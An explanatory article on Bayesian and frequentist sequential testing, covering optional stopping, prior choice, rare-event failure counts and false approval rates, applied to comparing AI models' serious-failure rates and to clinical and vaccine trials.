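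The quotation applies when the true hypothesis starts with a positive prior probability. Suppose the evaluator gives a 50% probability to exactly equal failure rates and spreads the other 50% over possible differences. She needs a Bayes factor of 99 against equality to bring its probability down to 1%. If the rates are equal, the probability that she ever reaches that Bayes factor, averaged as before over her prior for the common rate, is at most 1 in 99 by Ville's inequality. This limit depends on her prior probability of equality. If that were only 10%, she would need a Bayes factor of 11, and the limit would be 1 in 11.

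A flat prior gives zero probability to the two models having exactly equal failure rates, so the posterior divides all of its probability between "better" and "worse". When the models are equal, neither is true, and the posterior probability of "better" keeps fluctuating however much data is collected. At any large sample size chosen in advance, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, but if testing continues it will eventually pass 95%.

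In Rouder's example, the posterior probability of the alternative reaches 95% when the odds are 19 to 1, which requires the standardised difference Z to exceed √(2(1 + 1/n) ln(19√(n + 1))). For comparison, the last column of the table gives √(2 ln ln n), the approximate height of the peaks that Z keeps reaching by chance.

| Observations | Z needed, flat prior on the difference | Z needed, 50% prior probability of no difference | Height of chance peaks |
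|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.645 | 3.26 | 1.75 |
| 10,000 | 1.645 | 3.89 | 2.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.645 | 4.44 | 2.29 |

Under a flat prior, the Z required to reach the posterior threshold stays constant, and the peaks in Z eventually exceed it. If the prior puts a lump of probability on no difference, the required Z rises faster than the peaks. Wagenmakers and Gronau, in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, illustrate this with data simulated under the null hypothesis. The Bayes factor increasingly favours the null as the sample grows, so a researcher who waits for it to favour the alternative will probably never see that happen.

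So the reply to Armitage works for an evaluator who takes seriously the possibility that the failure rate hasn't changed. If she objects that two different models never have exactly equal failure rates, she is probably right, but then she can't use the 1963 reply to defend her flat prior.

### Priors that nobody quite believes

Calibration depends on the prior, and analysts often choose priors for convenience. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2018) reran Rouder's simulation, confirmed his result, and then changed how they generated the data.

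Their main example is a test of whether a new fertiliser changes the height of wheat, which averages 1 metre with the old fertiliser. For the size of the effect, they used a popular default prior, the Cauchy distribution. Because it has long tails, it gives a positive effect of six standard deviations or more a probability of over 1 in 20, compared with about 1 in a billion under a standard normal distribution. When they drew the true effects from this prior, the posterior odds were calibrated with or without optional stopping.

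They then fixed the new average height at 1.3 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and again generated 20,000 data sets under each hypothesis. With ten observations in each, the calculated odds were somewhat off. When they instead continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 or they had 25 observations, the odds were much further off, and those at early stops were on average significantly too high. They found similar results for the other effects they tried.

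A calculation with Rouder's simpler model suggests why. Suppose the true effect under the alternative is always 0.3 standard deviations, but the analyst still uses the wider normal prior. To reach odds of 10 to 1 after only five observations, their average must be 1.24 standard deviations from zero. Such an average is only about 2.6 times as probable with an effect of 0.3 as with no effect, so the real odds are about 2.6 to 1. If the odds reach 10 to 1 after 25 observations, the average is only 0.57 from zero and the real odds are about 12 to 1. Because the prior allows for large effects, the analyst can mistake an early run of luck for one. A stopping rule selects these early runs, while a test with a fixed sample size usually continues past them.

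De Heide and Grünwald classify default priors by the problems they cause under optional stopping:

| Type | Description | Example | Under optional stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A special prior for a quantity that both hypotheses share and that is not the object of the test | Jeffreys' prior for the spread of the measurements | Calibrated whatever the true value |
| I | A proper probability distribution that does not depend on the design or the data | The Cauchy prior for the effect | Calibrated on average over the prior, but not for particular effects |
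| II | A proper distribution that depends on the design, such as the sample size | A common default prior for regression | Unclear which prior to use once the sample grows |
| III | A prior that depends on the stopping rule, or most priors that do not add up to 1 | Jeffreys' prior for a failure rate when testing stops after a set number of failures | Impossible to check by drawing true values from the prior |

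The evaluator's flat priors are of Type I, so she keeps stopping-rule independence, but her posterior odds are calibrated only on average. She cannot use a Type 0 prior instead, because none exists for a failure rate. De Heide and Grünwald also simulated her problem, the comparison of two proportions, using default priors designed for it, and found that the posterior odds were not calibrated for particular rates.

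Jeffreys' prior is a standard default for a single failure rate, but it can be far from people's beliefs. For a fixed number of trials it is Beta(½, ½), which makes a rate within 1 percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as probable as one between 49% and 51%. Someone who believed this should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs 100 cents in the second, since the expected gain is about 0.1 cents. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior for testing, and most of them declined.

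A Bayesian who would accept such bets on her own prior is not affected by these results in the same way, since she expects the true rates to follow that prior. But de Heide and Grünwald quote Savage and Bruno de Finetti, the founders of this subjective school, as warning that people's opinions are too vague for any exact prior to capture. That warning matters to an evaluator because optional stopping worsens the consequences of using a prior that is somewhat wrong.

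### What repeated looks do to the Bayesian guarantees

Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence on the prior in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*. They simulated clinical trials with up to 500 normally distributed observations and a standard deviation of 1. The investigator checks the data between 1 and 500 times, at equal intervals, and declares the treatment effective once the posterior probability of a positive effect exceeds 95%.

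They first measured the false approval rate on data with no effect, and power on data with an effect of 0.111 standard deviations. The table compares an investigator who has an almost flat prior with one who has a strongly sceptical prior, a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sceptical prior carries as much information as 400 observations averaging zero.

| Looks | False approvals, nearly flat prior | Power, nearly flat prior | False approvals, sceptical prior | Power, sceptical prior |
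|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1% | 61% |
| 10 | 17% | 88% | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 31% | 92% | 3% | 69% |
| 500 | 40% | 93% | 4% | 70% |

The sceptical prior keeps the false approval rate below 5% even with a look after every observation, but it makes the trial miss many improvements. Its protection also depends on the trial ending at 500 observations. Adding a rule for giving up on unpromising treatments lowered both the false approval rate and power, but the false approval rate stayed well above 5% in most cases with several looks.

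A Bayesian could dismiss these figures because they assume the effect is exactly zero. So Massonnaud and colleagues also introduced a reviewer, who reads the result and whose prior may differ from the investigator's. They drew the true effects from the reviewer's prior, analysed the data with the investigator's prior, and calculated the ratio of correct to wrong declarations of success. All the priors are normal and centred on zero, and the columns give their standard deviations.

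| Looks | Both 0.05 | Both 0.25 | Both 1 | Investigator 10, reviewer 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 332 | 999 | 19 |
| 10 | 27 | 55 | 199 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 21 | 27 | 55 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 19 | 22 | 32 | 2.2 |

When the two priors agree, more looks make a declaration of success less reliable. Massonnaud and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that Bayesian inference is immune to repeated looks. However, a 95% threshold guarantees only 19 correct declarations for each wrong one, and the ratio is at least that high for all the matching priors. With a single look after 500 observations, the posterior is often far above 95%, so declarations are more reliable than the threshold guarantees. As the calibration proof predicts, constant checking removes this extra reliability because the investigator stops as soon as the posterior reaches 95%.

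The last column is more damaging. The investigator's nearly flat prior allows for enormous effects, while the reviewer expects small ones. With 500 looks, the reviewer should expect about 31% of the declared successes to be wrong, although the investigator's posterior probability for each was at least 95%. If the investigator is instead the more sceptical, the reviewer should expect fewer errors than the threshold allows. With prior standard deviations of 0.05 for the investigator and 0.25 for the reviewer, the reviewer should still expect 332 correct declarations for each wrong one after 500 looks.

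Massonnaud and colleagues also examined an investigator who adjusts the threshold to suit her own prior. If her prior had a standard deviation of 0.25, she would expect very few ineffective treatments to pass a 95% threshold, so she could lower it. She would need a threshold of only 70.1% with one look at the data, or 92.5% with 100 looks, to let through 5% of the ineffective treatments, averaged over her prior, and 80% of the effective ones. A reviewer who expected effects of around 0.01 would then learn almost nothing when the investigator declared a treatment effective, because there would be fewer than 1.25 correct declarations for each wrong one.

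They go too far when they say that the value of a positive conclusion from a trial with no planned end "will approach zero". That is true for a reviewer who is certain that there is no effect, but the calibration proof shows that for a reviewer who shares the investigator's prior, the ratio stays at 19 to 1 or better however long the trial lasts.

### Whether a Bayesian should still limit false approvals

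Arjas and Gasbarra draw the opposite practical conclusion and would drop the false approval rate altogether. They argue that regulators have been limiting the wrong quantity. A regulator who has just approved a treatment wants to know how likely it is that the approval was a mistake, and she cannot learn this from the frequency of approvals among hypothetical useless treatments. A posterior threshold limits that probability directly, and the threshold stays the same for any number of looks. To limit false approvals, designers have to raise the threshold with each additional look, which makes real improvements harder to detect. In trials that add new treatments as they go, designers may not even be able to calculate the false approval rate, since they do not yet know what they will be testing.

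They also propose a way to handle conflicting priors. Regulators would approve the prior used to declare success, and could insist on a sceptical one, while the sponsor's prior would only determine when to give up. Regulators could also require a minimum number of patients before the first look, which would reduce the prior's influence and prevent stopping on the earliest lucky results.

This is a reasonable defence if regulators can choose a prior that resembles the effects they will see. Arjas and Gasbarra acknowledge simulations in which performance worsened as the prior moved away from the true distribution of effects, especially with more looks. They reply that anyone who knows that distribution should use it as the prior. An expert who read an early version of the paper asked for error rates under a range of true effects, and they answered that simulations cannot settle a disagreement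 about foundations. But the request was practical, and their own simulations do not meet it. Those simulations use flat priors for both success rates, which Arjas and Gasbarra themselves consider unlikely in any real application.

The argument for keeping a limit is that people disagree about priors. Massonnaud and colleagues point out that the assumption of no effect acts as the most sceptical prior, so the error rate calculated from it is an upper bound on the risk of approving an ineffective treatment. They regard it as the only prior everyone could agree on, in the sense that nobody would calculate a higher risk. They add that if an investigator stops as soon as her posterior reaches 95%, a more cautious reader, who wants 99% certainty or an improvement of a useful size, will nearly always find the result inconclusive.

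Regulators have begun to accept both approaches. Arjas and Gasbarra report that a recent draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration no longer requires Bayesian trials to limit false approvals. They also report that experts disagreed sharply, in two commentaries on the draft, about whether to use Bayesian methods at all.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) argues that optional stopping causes difficulties mainly when people combine Bayesian inference with non-Bayesian decisions, such as deciding by whether a 95% interval excludes zero. A fixed 95% threshold for approval is open to the same criticism, because it does not depend on how much harm a wrong approval would do or how much another thousand trials would cost.

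For evaluating AI models, the most useful part of Arjas and Gasbarra's proposal is that someone other than the sponsor should approve the prior. A developer with a long record of careful comparisons could base the prior on how much its earlier models had improved, and an outsider could check that record. Without such a record, the outsider has little reason to trust a 95% posterior based on a flat prior. She can still calculate the false approval rate when the models have equal failure rates, as long as the developer tells her when it looked at the data and when it would have given up.

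## What changes when failures are rare

Most of the false approval rates given so far come from tests with enough data for the results to be approximately normal. Serious failures of AI models are usually too rare for that. OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol, for example, produced only 107 serious flags. When failures are this rare, the comparison depends only on a short list of which model produced each failure, and an evaluator can calculate the false approval rate exactly by counting the possible lists.

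### Whose failure comes next

Suppose the evaluator picks one of the two models at random for each trial. The next trial is a failure by the new model with probability ½ × p(new), and a failure by the old model with probability ½ × p(old), where p is a model's failure rate. If the trial does end in failure, the probability that it belongs to the new model is therefore

split of failures = p(new) / (p(new) + p(old))

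When the two models fail at the same rate, the split is one half, whether that rate is 20% or one in a million. If the new model fails half as often as the old one, the split is one third. After m failures in total, the number from the new model has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the split.

Statisticians who monitor the side effects of medicines already use this reduction. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (Wang and Boukai, 2025) uses the total number of side effects to estimate how common they are, and their split between two treatments to estimate which treatment is riskier. Following earlier work, it measures the study's progress by the number of side effects rather than the number of patients. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*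 (2022) uses the same binomial model to compare side effects in people who did and did not receive a product.

Trials that do not fail also give some information about which model is better, but very little when failures are rare. If both models fail at about rate p, the standardised difference Z computed from all the trials is 1/√(1 − p) times the Z computed from the failures alone. In the earlier example of 200 and 230 failures in 1,000 trials each, the posterior probability that the model with 200 failures is better is 94.9% with the non-failures and 92.6% without them. If the same failures had come from a million trials of each model, the two probabilities would be practically identical.

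*Simple Sequential A/B Testing* (Miller, 2015) shows the same effect for purchases on a website. To detect a 20% improvement, an ordinary fixed-length test, which also uses data from visitors who buy nothing, needs about 632 purchases if 1% of visitors buy, 606 if 5% buy, and 307 if half buy. Miller's test counts only purchases and can stop early. It needs an average of 569 purchases when the improvement is real, whatever the purchase rate, so ignoring the other visitors increases the number of purchases needed only when purchases are common.

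Zampieri (2025), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, compared the two approaches by analysing each simulated clinical study once with every patient and once with only the patients who suffered the event. Both methods work by betting on which group each patient came from, and they limit false positives under repeated checking. When a treatment lowered the event rate from 15% to 10%, the events-only method detected the effect in 43.7% of studies and the full-data method in 24.8%. When the treatment lowered the rate from 40% to 35%, the figures were 32.1% and 48.9%.

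The full-data method uses the same bet size for patients with and without the event, and at rates of 15% and 10% its bets on events are about a quarter of the right size for the true rates. A better full-data method would do at least as well as the events-only one, so the result doesn't show that throwing away data helps. But it suggests that an evaluator loses little by ignoring non-failures when failures are uncommon.

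The split is one half at equal rates only if both models have the same opportunity to produce failures that the evaluator will count. Zampieri warns that enrolling equal numbers of patients is not enough if doctors are more likely to detect events in one group. Similarly, an evaluator needs to give both models the same number of trials and the same mix of tasks, and grade them equally well. If the numbers of trials differ, the split at equal rates is the new model's share of the trials. In Apollo's test of 10,000 runs of Astra against 100 of Sol, Astra would have had 99% of the failures if the rates were equal.

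### The posterior after a handful of failures

For a low failure rate p, the probability of x failures in n trials is approximately proportional to pˣe⁻ⁿᵖ. Let t be the sum of the two models' failure rates and s the split, so that the new model's rate is st and the old one's is (1 − s)t. If the new model has failed x times and the old one y times in n trials each, the likelihood is proportional to

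sˣ(1 − s)ʸ × tˣ⁺ʸe⁻ⁿᵗ

The first factor depends only on the split and the second only on the sum of the rates. The number of trials, n, appears only in the second. More trials without failures therefore lower the evaluator's estimate of how often the models fail, but don't affect her estimate of the split.

Flat priors on the two rates give every value of the split equal weight, so its posterior is Beta(x + 1, y + 1). The posterior probability of being better is the part of this distribution below one half. A standard identity turns it into a question about coins:

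posterior probability of being better = P(more than x heads in x + y + 1 tosses of a fair coin)

For 3 failures against 6, the evaluator needs the probability of more than three heads in ten tosses. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 848 have more than three heads, so the probability is 82.8%, which matches the earlier figure of about 83% for the same counts.

The formula is an approximation because it ignores the non-failures, but the error is tiny. If the new model has not failed and the old one has failed four times, the formula gives 31/32, or 96.88%. The exact posterior from the two Beta distributions is 96.89% after 1,000 trials of each model and 96.88% after 10,000.

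Checking the posterior between failures adds almost nothing to the false approval rate. An evaluator who checks after every trial has, in effect, one look per failure. If she tests two models that each fail once in 10,000 trials, she could check the results 10,000 times and have only one or two opportunities to be misled.

### Counting the false approvals

If the new model has not failed and the old model has failed three times, the posterior is 15/16, or 93.8%, which is just short of the threshold. The evaluator approves the new model when the old one fails a fourth time. If the new model has failed once, the old one must fail six times before she approves, and if the new model has failed twice, the old one must fail eight times.

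Suppose an analyst checks the posterior after each failure. If the two models have equal failure rates, every order of failures between them is equally likely, so she can calculate the false approval rate by listing the possible orders and finding the fraction that lead to approval.

- **Four failures.** She approves only if all four belong to the old model. That is 1 of 16 orders, or 6.25%.
- **Seven failures.** She approves at 1 to 6 if she has not already done so. The new model's failure must be among the first four, because otherwise she would have approved at 0 to 4. It can take any of those four places, so there are 4 orders out of 128, which add 3.1 percentage points.
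- **Ten failures.** She approves at 2 to 8. Both of the new model's failures must be among the first seven, or she would have approved by then. There are 21 ways to choose two places out of seven, but in 3 of them both fall after the fourth failure, when she would already have stopped. The remaining 18 orders out of 1,024 add 1.8 points.

The same method gives the remaining rows of the table. The last column shows how often she would have approved a new model whose true failure rate is half the old one's. In that case the orders are no longer equally likely, and each has probability (1/3)ˣ(2/3)ʸ.

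| Failures at approval, new to old | Total | Posterior | Orders that first cross here | False approval rate so far | Approval rate so far if the new model halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 4 | 96.9% | 1 | 6.25% | 19.8% |
| 1 to 6 | 7 | 96.5% | 4 | 9.4% | 31.5% |
| 2 to 8 | 10 | 96.7% | 18 | 11.1% | 39.3% |
| 3 to 9 | 12 | 95.4% | 88 | 13.3% | 47.7% |
| 4 to 11 | 15 | 96.2% | 367 | 14.4% | 53.0% |
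| 5 to 12 | 17 | 95.2% | 1,817 | 15.8% | 58.7% |
| 6 to 14 | 20 | 96.1% | 7,775 | 16.5% | 62.4% |
| 7 to 15 | 22 | 95.3% | 39,399 | 17.5% | 66.5% |

The false approval rate rises in jumps because the evaluator can approve only when the old model fails, and only at certain failure totals. If she has not approved after four failures, she can't approve at the fifth or sixth. The jumps are uneven because the new model's required lead is 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 failures in successive rows. Approval is easier in rows where the required lead is the same as in the previous row, so the rate rises by 2.1 points at 12 failures, compared with 1.8 at 10.

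Miller also treats the lead as a gambler's winnings in a game of fair coin tosses. His test requires a constant lead, for which probability theory has an exact formula. The posterior-threshold rule requires a lead that grows with the number of failures, so the evaluator has to count row by row.

### Why the first possible approval is already above 5%

When the new model has no failures and the old one has four, the posterior probability that the new model is no better is only 3.1%. But if the models are equally good, all four failures come from the old one 6.25% of the time, so even an evaluator who looked only once, after exactly four failures, would exceed a 5% false approval rate.

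The earlier equality between the posterior and one minus the p-value does not hold here because it requires many failures. With a split of one half, the p-value is the probability that the new model would have x or fewer of the m failures. One minus the posterior is the average of that p-value and the probability of fewer than x failures. These two probabilities are nearly equal when there are many failures. At 0 to 4, the second probability is zero because the new model cannot have fewer than zero failures, so the average is half the p-value.

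As a result, the posterior-threshold rule approves the new model one old-model failure sooner than a one-sided significance test at the 5% level. The significance test would require 0 new-model failures to 5 old-model failures, 1 to 7, 2 to 9 and so on. If checked after every failure, it would falsely approve 10.5% of equal models by 22 failures, compared with 17.5% for the posterior rule. In the 1969 calculations, the error rate of repeated significance tests stayed low at first because a few coin tosses have few possible results, but an evaluator who uses a flat prior is less protected by this. Other priors would change the failure counts needed for approval.

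### An early result that reversed

Wang and Boukai apply their method to side effects of the H1N1 influenza vaccine in the 2009–2010 season. The data come from 24 successive looks, with equal allocation to exposed and unexposed groups. Their flat-prior analysis of which group has the higher risk uses the same posterior as the evaluator does.

| Look | Side effects in total | In the exposed group | Posterior probability that exposure does not raise the risk |
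|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 18 | 5 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | 50.0% |
| 14 | 172 | 91 | 22.4% |
| 15 | 190 | 107 | 4.1% |
| 24 | 251 | 157 | below 0.01% |

Someone waiting for a 95% probability that the vaccine was safer would have stopped at the first look, but the later data strongly supported the opposite conclusion.

Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain this. After the first look, about 65% of the side effects occurred in the exposed group. Had that been the split from the start, the chance of at most one exposed case in the first 12 would have been less than 1 in 10,000. The split may have changed during the season, or early reports may have reached the study unevenly. In either case, the coin-tossing model did not fit the early data. A posterior based on 12 events doesn't reveal such a problem, but an evaluator who had continued would have seen it by the fourth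 look.

Wang and Boukai test for harm using a weaker standard than 95%. They stop their one-sided test at the fourteenth look, when the posterior probability of a raised risk is 78%. An earlier analysis of the same data, designed to keep the false positive rate at 5%, signalled at the nineteenth look. Wang and Boukai consider it an advantage that their method needs no such error calculation, since the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. But they do not report their rule's false positive rate. With a look after every side effect, the rule would flag a harmless vaccine within the first two looks a quarter of the time, because two exposed cases in a row meet their standard.

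Their two-sided test, which checks for a difference between the two risks in either direction, has a similar problem. They report that it would stop at the eighteenth look, but by the standard they apply there, it should have stopped at the first, when the 1 to 11 split was already strong evidence of a difference.

### A fixed number of trials

An evaluator usually sets a budget in trials, not in failures. If she runs 5,000 trials of each model and both fail once in 1,000, she will see ten failures on average, but the actual number varies. How many failures occur tells her nothing about whose they are. She can therefore multiply the probability of first crossing the boundary at each total by the probability of seeing at least that many failures:

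6.25% × 99.0% + 3.1% × 87.0% + 1.8% × 54.2% + 2.1% × 30.3% + … ≈ 10.6%

The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates, always with 5,000 trials of each model.

| Old model's failure rate | Average total failures if rates are equal | False approval rate | Approval rate if the new model halves the failure rate | Approval rate if the new model never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 20 | 16.2% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
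| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10.6% | 28.3% | 73.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 5.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

For a fixed number of trials, rarer failures lead to fewer false approvals. Schultzberg and Frånberg found a false approval rate of 30.3% for normally distributed outcomes with the same 5,000 observations per version. When failures occur at a rate of 1 in 2,000, the false approval rate is close to the 5% one might naively expect from the threshold, and at 1 in 10,000 it is almost zero.

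The last two columns show that the evaluator's false approval rate is low because she hardly ever approves a model, good or bad. When the old model fails 1 time in 10,000, even a new model that never fails has only a 0.18% chance of approval. She can't approve anything until the old model has failed four times, and in 5,000 trials it fails 0.5 times on average. The test is too short to compare the two models, but an evaluator who learned that the false approval rate was 0.12% might conclude that the test was strict.

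In *The Low Base Rate Problem*, Miller (2014) likewise warns web companies with purchase rates in the single digits that there is a good chance they are wasting their time on A/B tests, because the tests are so unlikely to detect a real improvement. The rates in the table are far lower.

When failures are rare, the number of trials and the failure rate affect the false approval rate only through the expected number of failures. If the evaluator runs 50,000 trials of each model at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, she again expects ten failures in total, and the false approval rate returns to 10.6%. Checking less often than after every failure would lower the false approval rate somewhat, because the new model might fail again before she noticed that the posterior had passed 95%.

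### A fixed number of failures

She could instead continue until she has seen a set number of failures. She can then read the false approval rate directly from the table of orders, which does not depend on the models' failure rate. By 22 failures she will have approved 17.5% of equal models, whether they fail once in 100 trials or once in a million. Rarer failures only make the test longer, since 22 failures take an average of 11,000 trials of each model at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 110,000 at 1 in 10,000.

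These extra trials do improve her chances of approving a better model. A new model that halves the failure rate passes 66.5% of the time by 22 failures and 79% by 34. But the false approval rate also rises, to about 20% by 34 failures. At either total, a model that halves the failure rate is less than four times as likely to pass as one that makes no difference. If she thought both equally likely beforehand, learning only that the model passed should leave her nearly 80% confident that it is the better one.

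The approved models will also look better than they are. At every approval in the table, the old model has failed more than twice as often as the new one, so a model that halves the failure rate always looks better than that when it is approved. Zampieri found similar exaggeration in his simulations. When a treatment lowered the event rate from 40% to 35%, the median improvement when his full-data method stopped was 7.9 percentage points, although the true improvement was 5. This exaggeration occurred even though his stopping rule keeps false positives below 5%.

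Detecting smaller improvements takes many more failures. In one of Miller's examples, a test may need up to 170 events to have an 80% chance of detecting that one version's rate is 50% higher than the other's, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. If an old model fails once in 1,000 trials and a new one fails a third less often, reaching 170 failures in total takes about 100,000 trials of each.

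Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine study, a well-known test of this kind, had about 43,500 participants, but the companies scheduled their analyses by the number of confirmed cases, planning looks at 32, 62, 92, 120 and 164. Senn (2021) explains that with equal numbers in both groups, their analysis amounts to estimating the probability that a randomly chosen case belongs to the vaccine group. He adds that a simple binomial analysis of this proportion captures much of what the data can show. The final count was 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group.

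The companies would declare success if the posterior probability that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases was high enough. If the vaccine prevented exactly 30%, the expected share of cases in the vaccinated group would be 0.7/1.7, or 41.2%, which replaces the evaluator's one half. The Economics and R blog post *More on Biontech/Pfizer’s Covid-19 vaccine trial* simulated 100,000 studies of such a vaccine, using a 97.5% threshold and five looks at roughly the planned case numbers. The share of studies that wrongly declared success was 2.7% with only the final look and 7.2% with all five. The simulation needed no assumption about how many participants would catch the disease.

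BioNTech and Pfizer required 99.5% at the first four looks and 98.6% at the last, rather than 97.5% throughout. They planned to calibrate the thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at 2.5%, according to their study plan, quoted in *A look at Biontech/Pfizer's Bayesian analysis of their Covid-19 vaccine trial* (2020). Slides by Berry Consultants show that AstraZeneca and Moderna also scheduled looks by case count, and that both limited the false positive rate to 2.5% for a vaccine only 30% effective.

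### Testing until approval

If the evaluator sets no limit on trials or failures, she is certain to approve an equally good model eventually, even when failures are rare.

The wait can be very long. Between 17 and 34 total failures, the false approval rate rises from 15.8% to about 20.3%, as she approves about 5% of the equal models still in the test. With each further doubling of the failure count, she approves roughly the same share of those that remain. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, reaching 34 failures takes an average of 170,000 trials of each model. In a test without a limit, better and equal models will both pass, so she can't tell them apart by approval alone, although a better model will usually pass sooner.

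An evaluator can also move from one case to another without intending to. Suppose she plans 5,000 trials of each model, sees one failure, and reasonably decides she needs more data. If she keeps extending the test until she has 22 failures, her false approval rate rises from 0.12% under her original plan to 17.5%.

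## Approvals based on few failures or none

The counts at which the evaluator approves, such as 0 failures to 4, depend on her flat priors. When failures are rare, a different prior can double or nearly eliminate the chance that an equally good model passes at the first opportunity.

### How the prior sets the first approval

Suppose three evaluators watch the same trials. The first uses Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), for each model's failure rate. At low rates this amounts to a Beta(½, ½) prior on the split of failures between the models, which favours very lopsided splits. The second uses flat priors. The third, a sceptic, puts a Beta(5, 5) prior on the split, which gives a 95% probability that the two failure rates are within a factor of 3.7 of each other, compared with a factor of 39 under a flat prior on the split.

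When the new model has not failed and the old one has failed three times, the three evaluators' posterior probabilities that the new model is better are 96.7%, 93.8% and 80.6%, so the first evaluator approves and the other two continue. The table gives each evaluator's earliest approval. It also gives the results of checking after every failure up to a total of 22, calculated by counting orders as before.

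| Prior on the split | Earliest approval, new to old | Chance of that result at equal rates | False approval rate by 22 failures | Approval rate by 22 failures if the new model halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 0 to 3 | 12.5% | 24.2% | 70.7% |
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 0 to 4 | 6.25% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Sceptical, Beta(5, 5) | 0 to 7 | 0.8% | 6.7% | 48.1% |

The gap between the first two rows comes entirely from the earliest approvals. With Jeffreys' prior, the evaluator approves at 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 2 to 7, each one old-model failure sooner than with a flat prior. From the new model's third failure on, approval requires the same counts under both priors in this range, starting with 3 to 9.

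The sceptic misses more good models, but her approval is stronger evidence that a model is better. A model that halves the failure rate is about seven times as likely to pass her test as one that leaves it unchanged, compared with about four times under the flat prior and three times under Jeffreys' prior.

With hundreds of failures, these evaluators would hardly disagree. The sceptical prior has the weight of ten imaginary failures, five from each model. At 0 to 7, that is more than the seven real failures. In the earlier example, with 200 failures against 230, the imaginary failures are only 10 of the combined 440. The three posteriors, calculated from the failures alone, are then 92.6%, 92.6% and 92.4%. With 430 real failures in total, all three evaluators would approve at 197 to 233, and none would at 198 to 232.

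### A new model against a known failure rate

Sometimes the old model has been used for so long that its failure rate, p, is known accurately. The evaluator then tests only the new model, and trials without a failure become direct evidence in its favour. The old model would fail np times on average in n trials, and she can compare the new model's number of failures with that.

For a low p and a flat prior, the posterior probability that the new model is better after x failures is approximately the probability that a Poisson variable with mean np exceeds x. (The Poisson distribution describes the number of rare events when only their average is known.) If the new model has not failed, the posterior is 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, which reaches 95% when np is 3.00. Approval comes later after one failure, and later still after two.

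| Failures by the new model | Trials needed | Trials if p is 1 in 1,000 | False approval rate so far | Approval rate so far if the new model halves the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 3,000 | 5.0% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 4,740 | 7.6% | 36.3% |
| 2 | 6.30/p | 6,300 | 9.4% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 7.75/p | 7,750 | 10.8% | 55.1% |

To pass on the second row, an equally good model must fail once in the first 3.00/p trials, since otherwise it would already have passed, and must not fail again before 4.74/p. The probability of this is 3.00 × e⁻⁴·⁷⁴, or 2.6%, which brings the total to 7.6%.

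An evaluator who rejected the new model at its first failure would keep her false approval rate at 5%, even if she checked after every trial, because she could approve at only one point. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) shows that if she declares the failure rate to be below p after n trials without a failure, with n fixed in advance, she will be wrong with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ.

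With Jeffreys' prior, she would approve a model after only 1.92/p trials without a failure, and an equally good model would be approved this way 14.6% of the time. Including approvals after one, two or three failures, her false approval rate would be about 22%.

Overestimating the baseline also raises the false approval rate. With GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.135% as the baseline, an evaluator with a flat prior would approve a successor after about 2,200 runs without a serious flag. But that rate comes from only 73 flags, so Sol's true rate could easily be 20% lower. Then a successor no better than Sol would complete 2,200 runs without a serious flag about 9% of the time.

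### The rule of three

Doctors know the first row of that table in another form, the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in 1983. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on its probability. Showing that a rate is below p therefore takes 3/p trials without an event. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for reading reports of operations without complications, provided that n is above 30.

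*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. The absence of reactions is weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because an equally risky agent would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time.

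Winkler and colleagues object to using a standard "noninformative" prior in such a case. With 167 results and no failures, the upper limit can be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which of these priors the analyst picks. The symmetric ones also put half their probability on a risk above 50%, which no doctor would believe of a contrast agent. Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, they set the mean at the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times as high. The upper limit is then 0.11%.

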